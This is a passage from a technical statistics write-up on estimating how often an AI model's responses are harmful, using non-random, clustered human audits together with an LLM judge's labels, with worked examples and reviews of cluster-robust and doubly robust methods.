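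Anthropic's figures provide another rough benchmark for Γ. Sharma and colleagues' screening model kept 21.6% of a sample of conversations with user feedback and 7.35% of random traffic, so the odds of being kept differ by a factor of about 3.5. The screener looked for relevance to the study, not for harm, and the two samples may come from different periods. Even so, the figure suggests that a Γ of 1.5 would be too low for audits drawn from user feedback. With a Γ of 3.5, the top of the range for the invented log is 0.49%, just below the release threshold, and sampling error would push it over.

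Benchmarking against recorded features is less convincing when complaints trigger the audits, because the harm itself is the reason for the audit and no recorded feature is likely to affect selection as directly. In log A, a benchmark of 3 would have been far below the actual factor of 10.

### Variation in auditing that has nothing to do with harm

According to *Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (2026), inference is essentially impossible without further assumptions when selection depends on the outcome. The paper studies instrumental variables, which are recorded features that affect selection but are unrelated to the outcome given the other features.

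The day of the week might serve as an instrument. Suppose extra staff come in on Mondays and review random responses in addition to the complaints, and Monday's responses are no more or less harmful than other days'. If the harm rate among Monday's audits is lower than on other days, selection must depend on the harm. This test relies on the assumption about Mondays, which we cannot confirm from the audits alone. A lottery is a much better instrument because it affects which responses people review and has no connection with harm.

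### A small random audit

If the company draws responses at random from all its traffic and reviews every one it draws, it knows all the selection probabilities. Harmful responses can't enter the sample more often than harmless ones with the same record, except by chance. The data can again determine the harm rate, and the earlier methods for known probabilities apply.

The company shouldn't simply add the complaint-driven audits to the random ones, because that would bring the bias back. It can combine them by treating responses that already have labels as a separate group. Let Sᵢ equal 1 for those responses and 0 for the rest. Let Rᵢ now mark the random audits drawn from the rest, with known probabilities πᵢ. Then

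θ̂ = (1/N) × Σ [ SᵢYᵢ + (1 − Sᵢ)( m̂(Xᵢ) + Rᵢ(Yᵢ − m̂(Xᵢ))/πᵢ ) ]

The first term counts the harmful responses that reviewers had already found, each with a weight of 1. The second estimates the number of harmful responses among all the others. The company can fit the outcome model m̂ on the complaint-driven audits. The model's predictions will probably be too high, but the random audits correct for this. Keeping the two sets of audits separate also avoids using the same audits both to fit the model and to correct it.

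Counting the known cases adds little precision. If complaints had already uncovered a tenth of all harmful responses in the invented log, the standard error from 2,000 further random audits would fall by only about 5%. The selected audits are more useful as training data. Random audits find too few missed harms to train a model to recognize them, while complaints may supply dozens. A model trained on those could identify the unflagged responses most likely to be harmful, and auditing these as a separate group would lower the standard error.

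A random audit also gives evidence about Γ, although mostly for flagged responses. Suppose the company audits only 500 random responses, 62 of them flagged and 438 unflagged. If complaint-driven audits had put the harm rate among flagged responses at 39%, and the true rate is 24%, the gap would be about 2.7 standard errors, which the company would probably notice. Among the unflagged responses, reviewers would have an 84% chance of finding no harm, and the upper limit on the missed harm would then be about 0.68 points. A random audit this small removes the bias but leaves the interval wide.

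Privacy rules may prevent a fully random audit. In Sharma and colleagues' main sample of 1.5 million conversations, for example, automated classifiers processed the transcripts and nobody read the raw text. The company could instead draw responses at random and ask those users for permission to audit them. Users who refuse may have had more or fewer harmful conversations, so the company still needs a sensitivity analysis, but only for their responses. If users agree for 70% of the sampled responses and 0.20% of those are harmful, Γ = 2 gives a range of 0.17% to 0.24% for the whole log. The same Γ gave 0.11% to 0.34% with the complaint-driven audits alone.

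## Correlated prompts and users

A company that needs users' permission to review responses will want to review several from each person who agrees. Five responses from one user usually carry less information than five from different users, because the user may have made much the same request each time. The usual standard errors are calculated as if every audit were independent.

### Where the correlation comes from

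Someone who wants help writing threats may rephrase the request until the model complies, so harmful responses tend to come in runs. Within a conversation, each response builds on earlier ones, so if one response accepts a dangerous premise, later ones often will too. The correlation can be stronger in automated traffic. A developer may send the same prompt template thousands of times with only a name changed, and the responses will be nearly all harmful or nearly all harmless. The responses from one user, conversation or template form a cluster.

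The judge's errors are correlated too, because it tends to label similar text the same way. If it wrongly flags a crime-fiction template as a real threat, it will probably do so almost every time. In the invented log, one such template with 4,990 responses could account for every false alarm. If the developer stopped using that template, the judge's specificity would rise from 99.5% to 100% and its flag rate would fall to 0.16%. If the developer kept using the old specificity to correct the flag rate, it would then report a harm rate of −0.43%.

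Adding more judges has limited benefit. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten judges shared so many errors on the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset that they were worth only 2.89 independent judges. Even independent judges would not make responses to the same user independent.

### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the correlation between the human labels of two responses from the same cluster. For a yes-or-no label it has a simple meaning. If q is the chance that a response is harmful, given that another response from the same user is harmful, then

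ρ = (q − θ)/(1 − θ)

When harm is rare, ρ is almost equal to q, so a ρ of 0.3 means that if one response from a user is harmful, any other response from that user has about a 30% chance of being harmful.

Suppose the company audits m responses from each user, n in total, and each label has variance σ². The sum of one user's labels has variance mσ² from the labels themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs. The variance of the overall average is therefore

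Var(Ȳ) = (σ²/n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Survey statisticians call the bracket the design effect. With five audits per user and ρ = 0.3 it is 2.2, so the standard error grows by a factor of √2.2, or 48%. The table shows what happens to 2,000 audits of the invented log, without the judge, if the company draws users in proportion to their traffic:

| Audits per user | Users | Design effect | Standard error (percentage points) | Equivalent independent audits |
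|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 | 0.10 | 2,000 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.2 | 0.15 | 909 |
| 20 | 100 | 6.7 | 0.26 | 299 |
| 40 | 50 | 12.7 | 0.36 | 157 |

Values of ρ vary widely in practice. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured how alike a model's results were on related benchmark problems. For maths problems made from the same template, ρ was about 0.74. For programming tasks from the same code repository, the median ρ over 129 AI systems was 0.034, and most of that correlation arose because some repositories had harder tasks than others. A company has to estimate ρ from its own audits, which requires at least two audits from some users.

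### This log or future traffic

Whether the design effect applies depends on how the company chose its audits and which rate it wants to estimate. In *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017) argue that clustering is essentially a question of design. An adjustment is necessary, for example, when researchers first sample clusters and then sample units within them.

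As in survey sampling, a random sample of individual responses needs no adjustment for correlation if the company wants only this log's rate. An adjustment is needed if the company draws 400 users and reads five responses from each, because the estimate then depends on which users are drawn. One is also needed to predict next month's rate. Suppose the log contains 25,000 users with 40 responses each, and the within-user correlation ρ is 0.3. Even if reviewers labelled all million responses, the estimate of the long-run rate would have a standard error of 0.016 percentage points. Treating the responses as independent gives 0.004 points. OpenAI assumes independence when it calculates error bars for its forecasts.

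Clustering by user hardly affects a random sample of 2,000 audits, because reviewers rarely read two responses from the same user. When clusters differ in size, the average number of other audits from the same cluster replaces m − 1 in the design effect. Here, each audited response has 39 others from the same user, each with a 0.002 chance of being audited. The average is therefore 39 × 0.002, or 0.08, which gives a design effect of 1.02.

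A very large cluster can raise the design effect substantially. If one template produced 5% of the log, about 100 of the 2,000 audits would come from it. Averaged over all the audits, each would share its cluster with about 5 others, and with Qiu's ρ of 0.74 the design effect would be 4.7. The randomly chosen audits would still measure this log's harm rate well, but next month's rate would depend heavily on what the large templates were that month.

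### The rate per response and the rate per user

Let user g have M_g responses in the log, H_g of them harmful, and let there be G users. The harm rate used so far gives every response equal weight, while the average rate per user gives every user equal weight:

θ = Σ H_g / Σ M_g

θ_user = (1/G) × Σ (H_g / M_g)

The harm rate per response differs from the average harm rate per user when heavy and light users have different harm rates. Suppose half the responses in a hypothetical log come from 1,000 users with 500 responses each, at a harm rate of 0.36%, and the other half from 50,000 users with ten responses each, at 0.04%. The rate per response is 0.20%, but the average rate per user is 0.046%. A third measure, the share of users who received at least one harmful response, could be as high as 2.4%.

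A company can easily estimate the rate per user when it wants the rate per response, or the reverse. If it selects users with equal probability and audits five responses from each, the plain average of the labels estimates the rate per user. To estimate the rate per response, it has to weight each user's average by M_g, the user's number of responses, or select users with probability proportional to M_g. If it instead samples responses with equal probability, it has to weight each audit in proportion to 1/M_g to estimate the rate per user.

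### Standard errors from cluster totals

The design effect assumes a single ρ for all clusters. The cluster-robust standard error avoids that assumption by working with one total per cluster. Write the error of the audit average as

Ȳ − θ = (1/n) × Σ e_g, where e_g is the sum of (Yᵢ − θ) over the audits in cluster g

If the clusters are independent, the variance of this sum is the sum of the variances of the e_g, whatever the correlation inside each cluster. Each e_g averages zero, so its square estimates its variance. Replacing θ with its estimate gives

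SE = (1/n) × √( Σ ê_g² )

Squaring a cluster's total multiplies each pair of labels in the cluster together, so correlated labels increase the variance estimate without a model of the correlation. When clusters are the same size, the formula reproduces the design effect on average.

Suppose reviewers audit five responses from each of 400 users and find four harmful ones. If four different users received them, the standard error of the harm rate is 0.10 percentage points, the same as for independent audits. If two users received two each, it is 0.14 points. If one user received all four, it is 0.20 points, as large as the estimated rate.

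Economists have used clustered standard errors for decades. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommended them for language model benchmarks, many of which include several questions about one text or the same question in several languages. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on MGSM, which has 250 maths problems in ten versions each, and 1.10 on RACE-H, another reading test. Miller advises developers to publish the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

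*Beyond Point Estimates* (Hong, Lim and Bae, 2026) extends the method to sensitivity, specificity and other measures of classifier performance. For specificity, each cluster's total is the sum of (correct − c) over its harmless audits, where "correct" is 1 if the judge left the response unflagged and 0 otherwise. In the earlier audit with ten false alarms among 1,996 harmless responses, the ordinary standard error of the specificity was 0.16 percentage points. If all ten came from one template, the cluster-robust standard error would be 0.50 points. Since the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by 0.795, that alone would give a harm rate of 0.20% a standard error of 0.63 points.

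In simulations with 50 to 200 clusters and strong, constant correlation within each cluster, ordinary 95% intervals for sensitivity and specificity covered the true value only 18% to 33% of the time, while cluster-robust intervals covered it 92% to 95% of the time. The cluster-robust intervals were less reliable with only 25 clusters, and measures that depend on the positive class, such as the F₁ score, were unstable when only 1% of cases were positive, which is still five times the harm rate in the invented log.

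Hong and colleagues also show how clustering can change a conclusion. They tested whether a model that recognises activities such as walking from phone sensors could beat a benchmark score of 0.755. It scored 0.774 on data from 25 people. Treating every measurement as independent gave a standard error of 0.004, so the model seemed to clearly beat the benchmark. The cluster-robust standard error was 0.020, which was too large to support that conclusion.

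### Users with some audited and some unaudited responses

PPI++ compares judge labels in the audits with judge labels in the rest of the log. Its usual standard error treats these as two independent samples, which they are not if a user has responses in both. A method by Kluger and colleagues handles clusters with a bootstrap, but it requires reviewers to audit all of a cluster or none of it. In October 2026, David Broska and Michael Howes removed that restriction in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference*.

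Their estimator is ordinary PPI++, except that it averages the judge's labels over the unaudited responses instead of the whole log, which makes almost no difference when audits are sparse. The new part is the standard error. With r = n/(N − n), the ratio of audited to unaudited responses, each user has two totals over all of their responses:

ε_g = Σ Rᵢ(Yᵢ − θ)

Z_g = Σ [Rᵢ − r(1 − Rᵢ)] (fᵢ − F)

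The first is the same as e_g above. The second compares the judge's labels on the user's audited responses with those on the unaudited ones, scaled down by r so that the two sides balance over the whole log. The error of the estimate is then approximately a sum over users:

θ̂ − θ ≈ (1/n) × Σ (ε_g − λZ_g)

The standard error follows as before, by squaring each user's estimated total:

SE = (1/n) × √( Σ (ε̂_g − λẐ_g)² )

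This is again a parabola in λ, with its lowest point at

λ* = Σ ε̂_gẐ_g / Σ Ẑ_g²

The formula looks like the earlier slope, but the regression is now between user totals instead of single responses. The two formulas can give considerably different values of λ. If every cluster contains one response, the new formula reduces to the old one.

Suppose a user in the invented log, where r is 2,000/998,000, has 500 flagged responses, one of them audited. The audited response contributes 1 − F to Z_g, and the other 499 contribute −499r(1 − F), which cancels it. Z_g is zero, so the judge's labels do nothing to reduce the error caused by this user's presence in the log. If reviewers had audited all 500, Z_g would be large, and the judge's labels could be used to detect that the audits contained far too many of this user's flagged responses.

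The interval is valid in large samples if users are sampled independently and all of a given user's responses are equally likely to be audited. The audit probability may differ between users, but it must not depend on the responses or the judge's labels, so flagged responses cannot be audited at a higher rate than others.

### A test on television news

Broska and Howes tested the method on Japanese television news. People had labelled 67,062 frames from 2,266 broadcasts, and the task was to estimate how often the prime minister was on screen (10.9% of the time). A face recognition system was used in place of an LLM judge. It missed 18% of his appearances, so its labels alone gave an estimate about 1.8 percentage points too low.

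Each broadcast was a cluster of 3 to 438 frames. The intraclass correlation was 0.71 for the human labels and 0.50 for the system's errors, so subtracting the predictions removed only part of the correlation. In each of 2,500 repetitions, the researchers drew 2,266 broadcasts with replacement and revealed between 5% and 95% of the human labels. One design revealed all the labels in the chosen broadcasts, and the other revealed the labels of individually chosen frames.

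Ordinary 95% PPI++ intervals contained the true share in only 25% to 54% of repetitions. The cluster-robust intervals covered it in 93% to 95% of repetitions in every setting except one. Coverage fell to 88% when the researchers labelled 5% of the broadcasts (about 113) in full.

The ordinary intervals had low coverage when the target was the share in a wider set of broadcasts than those sampled. When frames were chosen individually, the typical error was 0.73 percentage points with 5% of the labels and 0.69 points with 95% of them. Nearly all of this error came from which broadcasts were in the sample, and more labels could not reduce that part. If the target were only the share in the sampled broadcasts, the ordinary interval should have done far better in this design.

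### Spreading the audits

When 5% of the frames had labels, concentrating the labels in whole broadcasts gave a typical error of 1.36 points, nearly twice the 0.73 points from spreading them over all broadcasts. When at least half the frames had labels, concentrating them raised the error by no more than 7%. Harm audits cover far less than 5% of a log, so they are in the range where spreading the labels matters most.

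The design also affects how much the judge's predictions reduce the error. When labels were scarce and covered whole broadcasts, the predictions cut the error by about half. When labels were spread across broadcasts, the predictions cut it by 17% at the 5% level and by at most 5% at higher levels. The larger reduction does not justify auditing whole clusters, because spread labels had an error of only 0.88 points even without predictions.

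Broska and Howes give a formula that predicts a design's error before anyone collects the labels. Its predictions were within 5% of the simulated error in all 209 designs they tried, though they calculated them using the true variances and correlations. Estimates of these from a small pilot can be so unstable that the predicted variance comes out negative.

Their formula leaves out cost, and spreading is not free. A reviewer often has to read the whole conversation to judge one response, and the next response in it then takes little extra time. If opening a conversation costs c₁ and judging each response costs c₂, a standard result from survey sampling gives the best number of audits per conversation:

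m = √( (c₁/c₂) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )

If reviewers need four minutes to read a conversation's context and one minute to judge each response, and the correlation between responses in the same conversation is ρ = 0.3, the best number of responses to judge per conversation is about three. An hour of review then gives as much information as 16 independent audits, compared with 12 if reviewers judge either one or ten responses per conversation.

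### Few clusters, or a few very large ones

The cluster-robust formula tends to underestimate the variance when few clusters supply the information. In *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists, MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022) warn that no number of clusters is always enough. They say 20 can be adequate in favourable cases, while 200 are too few in unfavourable ones. In the television data, the researchers used the same method to estimate how screen time changed between two political periods. Labelling 5% of the broadcasts in full gave them only about 15 from the later period, and coverage was 81%.

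The most common correction multiplies the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is now the number of clusters with audits. It also replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from Student's t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom. *JudgeSense* (2026) does this for 25 LLM judges from eight vendors. It treats each vendor as a cluster because a vendor's models share training data and methods. With eight clusters, 1.96 becomes 2.36.

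MacKinnon and colleagues find that the jackknife is usually more reliable. The analyst removes one cluster at a time, recomputes the estimate without it, and calculates

SE² = [(G − 1)/G] × Σ (θ̂ without cluster g − θ̂)²

This also shows which clusters matter most, and readers should be told if removing one user halves the harm rate. The guide also recommends the wild cluster bootstrap, which creates artificial datasets by choosing clusters at random and flipping the sign of every residual in them. Statisticians developed it for linear regression, and Broska and Howes leave adapting it to PPI++ for future work.

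These corrections can only use the clusters in the audit. In Qiu's study, an ordinary 95% interval from 100 maths problems had 51% coverage when the problems came from ten templates. Resampling whole templates raised coverage to 85%. For 40 programming tasks, resampling whole repositories gave 53% coverage when there were two repositories and 0% when there was only one, because every resample was the same.

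Qiu instead estimated ρ from a separate pilot and widened the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. Coverage then rose to between 93% and 98%, even with a single repository. Coverage was lower, at 76% with ten templates, for the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds. A company with a year of audits can likewise estimate ρ from earlier months.

An outside value of ρ is especially useful when reviewers find no harm, because every cluster total is zero and so is the cluster-robust standard error. Korn and Graubard suggested in 1998 dividing the number of audits by the design effect before computing an exact interval. If the 1,752 unflagged audits came from users with five audits each and ρ were 0.3, they would count as 796 independent audits. The upper limit on the harm rate among unflagged responses, by the rule of three, would be 0.38% instead of 0.17%.

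Very unequal cluster sizes make statistical tests unreliable even when there are many clusters. MacKinnon and colleagues describe a simulation in which half the data came from a single cluster. With 201 clusters, tests that should have rejected a true value 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time. Data on US incorporations, clustered by state, are this unequal because about half of all incorporations are in Delaware. A chat log dominated by one business customer would have the same problem.

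A common condition for cluster-robust intervals is that the square of the largest cluster's size, divided by the sample size, shrinks towards zero as the sample grows. *Non-Robustness of the Cluster-Robust Inference* (2022) proves that this condition fails when cluster sizes follow a power law with an exponent below 2, which means that more than a quarter of the clusters above any given size are also above twice that size. Traffic per user could easily be that uneven. MacKinnon and colleagues give a condition that tolerates more uneven sizes when correlation inside clusters is strong, but it still does not allow one cluster to keep a fixed share of the sample.

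*Genuinely Robust Inference for Clustered Data* (2023) proposes alternatives for such data, including a size-adjusted estimator suited to Zipf's law, under which the largest cluster is about twice as large as the second. A simpler method works for the rate in one particular log. To ensure that the audit includes its largest accounts, the company can make each one a separate group, audit a random sample from each, and weight the results by the accounts' known shares of the log.

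The company must also decide what counts as a cluster. Conversations sit inside users, so clustering by conversation misses any correlation between one user's conversations. The coarser level is usually safer if it leaves enough clusters, and a cautious rule is to report whichever level gives the larger standard error. Templates are harder, because many users may send the same one and one user may send several. Two-way clustering handles this by computing the variance three times:

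Var = Var(by user) + Var(by template) − Var(by user and template together)

The last term subtracts the pairs of responses that share both a user and a template, because the first two terms both count them. Cluster-Robust PPI++ allows only one kind of cluster, so a company that uses it has to cluster by either user or template, or merge users who share a template into one larger cluster.

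## Non-random selection and clustering together

The doubly robust estimator corrects for audit selection that depends on recorded features, and the cluster-robust standard error allows for correlated responses. Most logs need both. A single interval can combine them and keep roughly its stated coverage, but the analyst has to account for clusters at every step of the calculation, and a small audit of rare harms can easily violate the conditions the interval relies on.

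### Why the separate solutions don't add up

The theorem in *Cluster-Robust Prediction-Powered Inference* does not apply if auditors check flagged responses more often, follow up on complaints, or audit heavy users at a higher rate. It also requires the average audit probability to stay above a fixed minimum as the log grows.

The doubly robust method of Guerdan and colleagues, by contrast, allows selection on recorded features but treats ratings as independent draws. Its algorithm splits individual ratings into folds at random, which in the DICES data puts ratings of the same conversation in different folds. Its variance formula adds one squared term per rating.

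Assigning individual responses to folds at random undermines cross-fitting. Suppose the invented log has 25,000 users with 40 responses each, reviewers audit five responses from each of 400 users, and the analyst uses five folds. For 99.8% of the audits, the training folds then contain another audit from the same user. A flexible outcome model can learn to identify these users by their style or favourite topics and predict harm from their other audited responses. This reduces its errors on the held-out audits, but not on responses from the 24,600 users nobody audited. As with other overfitting, the correction and the standard error will both be too small.

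### The combined procedure

The combined procedure keeps all of a cluster's responses together at every stage:

1. Choose the clusters, usually users.
2. Deal whole clusters into, say, five folds at random.
3. Cross-fit the outcome and selection models over these folds, as before. Both models can use the user's recorded history as well as the response's own features.
4. Calculate φ = m̂ + R(Y − m̂)/π̂ for every response. The average of all N values is the estimate θ̂.
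5. Subtract θ̂ from every value and add up the differences within each cluster: T_g = Σ (φᵢ − θ̂).
6. Calculate SE = (1/N) × √( Σ T_g² ).

A toy case shows what the last two steps do. Six users have two responses each, and the values of φ − θ̂ are:

| User | Values | Total | Total squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 3 | 6 | 36 |
| 2 | −1, −1 | −2 | 4 |
| 3 | −1, −1 | −2 | 4 |
| 4 | 1, 1 | 2 | 4 |
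| 5 | −1, −1 | −2 | 4 |
| 6 | −1, −1 | −2 | 4 |

An analyst who treats the 12 responses as independent squares each value separately. The squares add up to 28, so the standard error is √28/12, or 0.44. To account for clustering, the analyst instead adds up each user's values and squares the totals. These squares add up to 56, so the standard error is √56/12, or 0.62. It is larger because each user's second response repeats the first, so the 12 responses contain only as much information as six. With so few clusters, the analyst should also apply the small-sample correction and use the t distribution. The 95% interval then extends 1.76 to either side of the estimate, about twice the 0.86 from the response-level calculation.

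In the invented log, the large values come from missed harms. With the best split of 2,000 audits, each missed harm that reviewers find adds about 567 to its user's total. Two such harms contribute 0.080 percentage points to the standard error if they come from different users, and 0.113 if they come from the same user.

Some products have a few very large customers instead of thousands of small ones. *Blurring cluster randomized trials and observational studies using Two-Stage TMLE* (2022) describes Two-Stage TMLE, a doubly robust method, for medical trials. The method fits the models separately in each cluster, so the relation between features and harm can differ between customers. It then treats each cluster's estimate as a single observation. A company could do this for accounts with hundreds of audits each, weighting each account by its traffic, but not for users with only five audits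 each.

### When the interval is valid

In large samples, the combined interval is valid under four conditions:

- Selection depends only on recorded features, which may include the user's history.
- Every kind of response, from every kind of user, has some chance of an audit.
- Reviewers have audited many clusters, and no single cluster dominates the variance.
- The product of the two models' errors shrinks faster than the standard error.

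The user's history matters because reviewers often choose a response for reasons that aren't in its own record. If a moderator reads more from users with several earlier flags, two responses with the same topic and score can have different audit probabilities and harm rates. Adding the number of earlier flags to the models of audit probability and harm rate can fix this. The history should exclude human labels from the user's other audits, because those labels exist only for users whom reviewers have already selected.

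For rare harms, the number of audited clusters can be misleading because most contain no harm and provide little information about how much harm varies. With the best split, an audit finds no unflagged harm about half the time. If unflagged harms always came in pairs from the same user, this would happen about 70% of the time. When an audit finds no unflagged harm, that harm adds nothing to the squared totals, so the interval is too narrow even with the right clusters.

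The last condition is in one respect easier to meet with clustered responses than with independent ones. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) points out that strong correlation inside clusters makes the standard error shrink more slowly, so the models' errors can shrink more slowly too and still meet the condition. But the models also have less to learn from, because a thousand near-identical responses from one template give an outcome model little more information than one of them would.

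### When one complaint opens a user's whole history

Suppose the 2,000 harmful responses in the invented log went to 200 of the 25,000 users. Those users received an average of ten each, with a standard deviation of five, which corresponds to a within-user correlation of about 0.3. Fifty users complain, including 20 of the 200 affected users and 30 of the others. Reviewers read all 40 responses to each user who complains.

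Reviewers read 2,000 responses. If the 20 affected users are typical, 200 of the responses are harmful, or 10%, which is fifty times the true rate. Dropping the response that each user complained about only lowers the rate to 9% of the remaining 1,950. The rate stays high because each complaint also brought the user's other responses into the sample, and harmful responses tend to go to the same users.

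Recording the complaint and adding it to the selection model doesn't help either. Every user who complained is audited with probability 1 and everyone else with probability 0, so there is no overlap. The company needs other recorded features that explain who complains.

The judge's labels might do this. Suppose all 200 affected users have at least four flagged responses and no one else does. One in ten of them complained, so each audited history stands for ten. Their responses make up 0.8% of the log, and if a quarter of those are harmful, this gives the correct estimate of 0.20%. This works only if every user in the group is equally likely to complain. If the chance of a complaint rises in proportion to the number of harmful responses, the audited users will have received an average of 12.5 harmful responses each instead of ten, and the estimate will be 0.25%. The remaining bias comes from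 selection on the harm itself, so the company would need a sensitivity analysis with Γ, applied to users instead of responses.

The standard error also has to reflect that only 20 of the affected users had their histories audited. It is 0.022 percentage points when calculated from user totals. Treating these users' 800 responses as independent gives 0.012 points, and a 95% interval based on that figure would cover the true rate only about 72% of the time. The standard error has to be calculated from user totals even if the company only wants the rate for this one log, because each complaint brings 40 responses into the audit at once.

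The other 30 histories contain 1,200 harmless responses. With 40 audits per user and a correlation of 0.3, these are equivalent to about 94 independent audits, so the rule of three gives an upper limit of about 3% on the harm rate for the rest of the log. If all 1,200 audits were independent, the limit would be 0.25%. Clustering also limits the information available to the selection model, because the 2,000 audited responses came from only 50 decisions to audit a user's history.

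The earlier formula for combining selected and random audits works better here. The 50 complaint histories then add no sampling error to the rate for this log, and random audits spread over the other 24,950 users will rarely include two from the same user.

### Evidence from spatial data

*Spatially Robust Inference with Predicted and Missing at Random Labels* (Salerno, Wu and McCormick, 2026) provides the fullest test of selection and dependence together, using spatial data. It studies cases where a model predicts an outcome everywhere, people check it in only a few places, and nearby places resemble each other. The choice of places to check may depend on recorded features and on location.

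They use the usual doubly robust estimate with cross-fitting. They compute the standard error with Timothy Conley's method, which multiplies the values for each pair of places and gives nearby pairs more weight. They make two changes for dependent data.

The first is a buffer around each fold. Before fitting the models, they remove training observations that are too close to the held-out fold. In a harm log, a company could similarly remove training responses whose prompts nearly duplicate a held-out prompt, even if the two prompts come from different users.

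The second change deals with a side effect of cross-fitting. All the observations in a fold use the same two fitted models, so they share those models' errors. Conley's method can mistake this shared error for correlation between neighbours. Salerno and colleagues therefore subtract each fold's average before calculating the spatial part of the variance, and then add a separate term for the differences between folds:

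V_between = [K/(K − 1)] × Σ (n_k/n)² (φ̄_k − θ̂)²

where K is the number of folds, n the number of observations, and n_k and φ̄_k the size and average of fold k.

In their hardest simulation, they drew 600 points from a strongly correlated map. Five per cent of each sample came from a single neighbourhood. A fifth of the points had labels, and the chance of a label depended on recorded features. The coverage of 90% intervals was:

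| Method | Coverage | Average width |
|---|---|---|
| PPI++ | 54% | 0.27 |
| Doubly robust, assuming independence | 82% | 0.32 |
| Doubly robust, Conley's standard error | 87% | 0.35 |
| Doubly robust, with the correction for folds | 90% | 0.43 |

With randomly chosen labels, PPI++ had 80% coverage on the same kind of map. Non-random selection therefore lowered coverage more than correlation did in this test, and correcting for selection improved it the most. The ranking could easily differ for a log in which a few templates produce most of the traffic.

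These simulations used the true selection probabilities, so they tested the standard error but not the selection model. Salerno and colleagues also ran tests on five real datasets, including ones on deforestation and malaria, where they had to estimate the probabilities. With non-random labels, the average coverage of 90% intervals was 73% for PPI++, 82% for the doubly robust estimate with Conley's standard error, and 87% with the correction for folds.

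That last gain is probably due in large part to wider intervals. It came from a version with five folds and a t distribution, which produced intervals 38% wider than those from Conley's standard error alone. With ten folds and the normal distribution, average coverage was again 82%, though each of these figures is based on few repetitions.

The method would need changes before a company could use it on sparse audits. Salerno and colleagues raise any estimated selection probability below 0.10 to 0.10, which suits their design because no true probability was lower. In the invented log, where a typical probability is 0.002, this rule would cut each audit's weight from about 500 to 10 and remove nearly all of the correction.

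### Clustering by user and template at once

Assigning each user to a single fold doesn't stop information leaking between users who share a prompt template. If a template appears in both the training folds and the held-out fold, the outcome model can memorise the outcomes of that template's responses. *Multiway Cluster Robust Double/Debiased Machine Learning* (Chiang, Kato and colleagues, 2019) solves this by splitting the data along both cluster dimensions, which here means by both user and template.

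In a harm log, the analyst would divide the users into K groups and, separately, the templates into K groups. For each pair of one user group and one template group, the models train only on responses whose user and template are both outside those groups. They then predict labels for the responses that belong to both groups, so no held-out response shares a user or a template with the training data.

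This leaves much less data for training. With K = 2, there are four rounds, and each trains on about a quarter of the audits (500 of 2,000). With K = 3, there are nine rounds, and each trains on about 890. Chiang and colleagues recommend K = 2 with lasso or elastic net, two forms of regression that keep only the most useful features. They also suggest repeating the procedure with new random splits and averaging the results to reduce dependence on any one split.

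The variance estimate adds the products of values for all pairs of responses that share a user, and for all pairs that share a template. Precision depends on the number of users or the number of templates, whichever is smaller, so a log with 25,000 users and 20 templates has an effective sample size closer to 20 than to 25,000. Chiang and colleagues applied the method to data on 557 car models in 20 markets, and got the largest standard errors when they allowed for clustering by both car model and market.

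Splitting 20 templates in two leaves each model only ten to learn from. Chen and Chiang (2026), in *Cross-Fitting-Free Debiased Machine Learning with Multiway Dependence*, show that the analyst can instead fit both models on all the data if the models are simple enough. The models' errors must shrink faster than n^(−1/4), where n is the number of clusters of the scarcer kind. Their complexity, measured by the number of features in a sparse regression or leaves in a decision tree, must also grow more slowly than about n^(1/4). For 400 clusters, n^(1/4) is about 4.5, which suggests the scale but isn't a literal limit, because the condition concerns a rate of growth. A logistic regression on the judge's score and a few features may qualify, but a language model fine-tuned on the audits would still need cross-fitting.

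Chen and Chiang also cover logs in which most users never send most templates and some send the same template many times. Their variance estimate, like that of Chiang and colleagues, counts each response's squared term twice, once among pairs that share a user and once among pairs that share a template. This makes the interval too wide if responses are nearly independent. The earlier two-way formula subtracts the overlap, which avoids this problem but can produce a negative variance estimate.

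Salerno and colleagues tested a two-way version of their method in a simulation with non-random labels. When correlation was weakest, 90% intervals covered the true value 95% of the time with the ordinary two-way formula and 85% with their correction for folds. Cross-prediction, which assumes independent data and random labels, covered it 53% of the time. With strong correlation, both two-way intervals were much wider than necessary.

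It is often unclear where one template ends and the next begins. *Inference for Dependent Data with Learned Clusters* (Cao, Hansen and colleagues, 2018) forms clusters from a measure of distance between observations, which for prompts could be how much their wording differs. Its proofs apply to tests that estimate the same quantity separately in every cluster and compare the results, not to ordinary cluster-robust standard errors. Such tests suit a regression coefficient better than a harm rate that differs from topic to topic. The proofs also exclude data in which a small region contains a large share of the observations, as in a log full of near-identical prompts. Clusters formed this way are useful for checking whether the standard error changes much, but they don't guarantee coverage.

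### What is proved and what is only argued

For a company with sparse, non-random, clustered audits, no published theorem seems to cover estimated selection probabilities, an audited share that shrinks as the log grows, and correlated responses all at once.

*Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence* proves that, with estimated selection probabilities and clustered data, the bias of the doubly robust estimate still depends on the product of the two models' errors. It extends work by Park and Kang, who had to assume a fixed maximum cluster size, to clusters that grow with the data. Salerno and colleagues prove less than their title may suggest. Their theorem shows that the interval is valid only after assuming that the models' errors become negligible and that the variance estimate converges to the right value. It also requires every selection probability to stay above a fixed minimum.

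The two-way theorem of Chiang and colleagues requires the fourth moment of the values φ − θ to stay bounded. This condition fails when the audited share shrinks, because the weights 1/π grow without limit. Zhang and colleagues allow a shrinking share and estimated selection probabilities, but only for independent responses. Such gaps are common in the field. For example, Carlson and Dell's method treats selection probabilities as known, and Song and colleagues note that Carlson and Dell argue without proof that it would also work with estimated ones.

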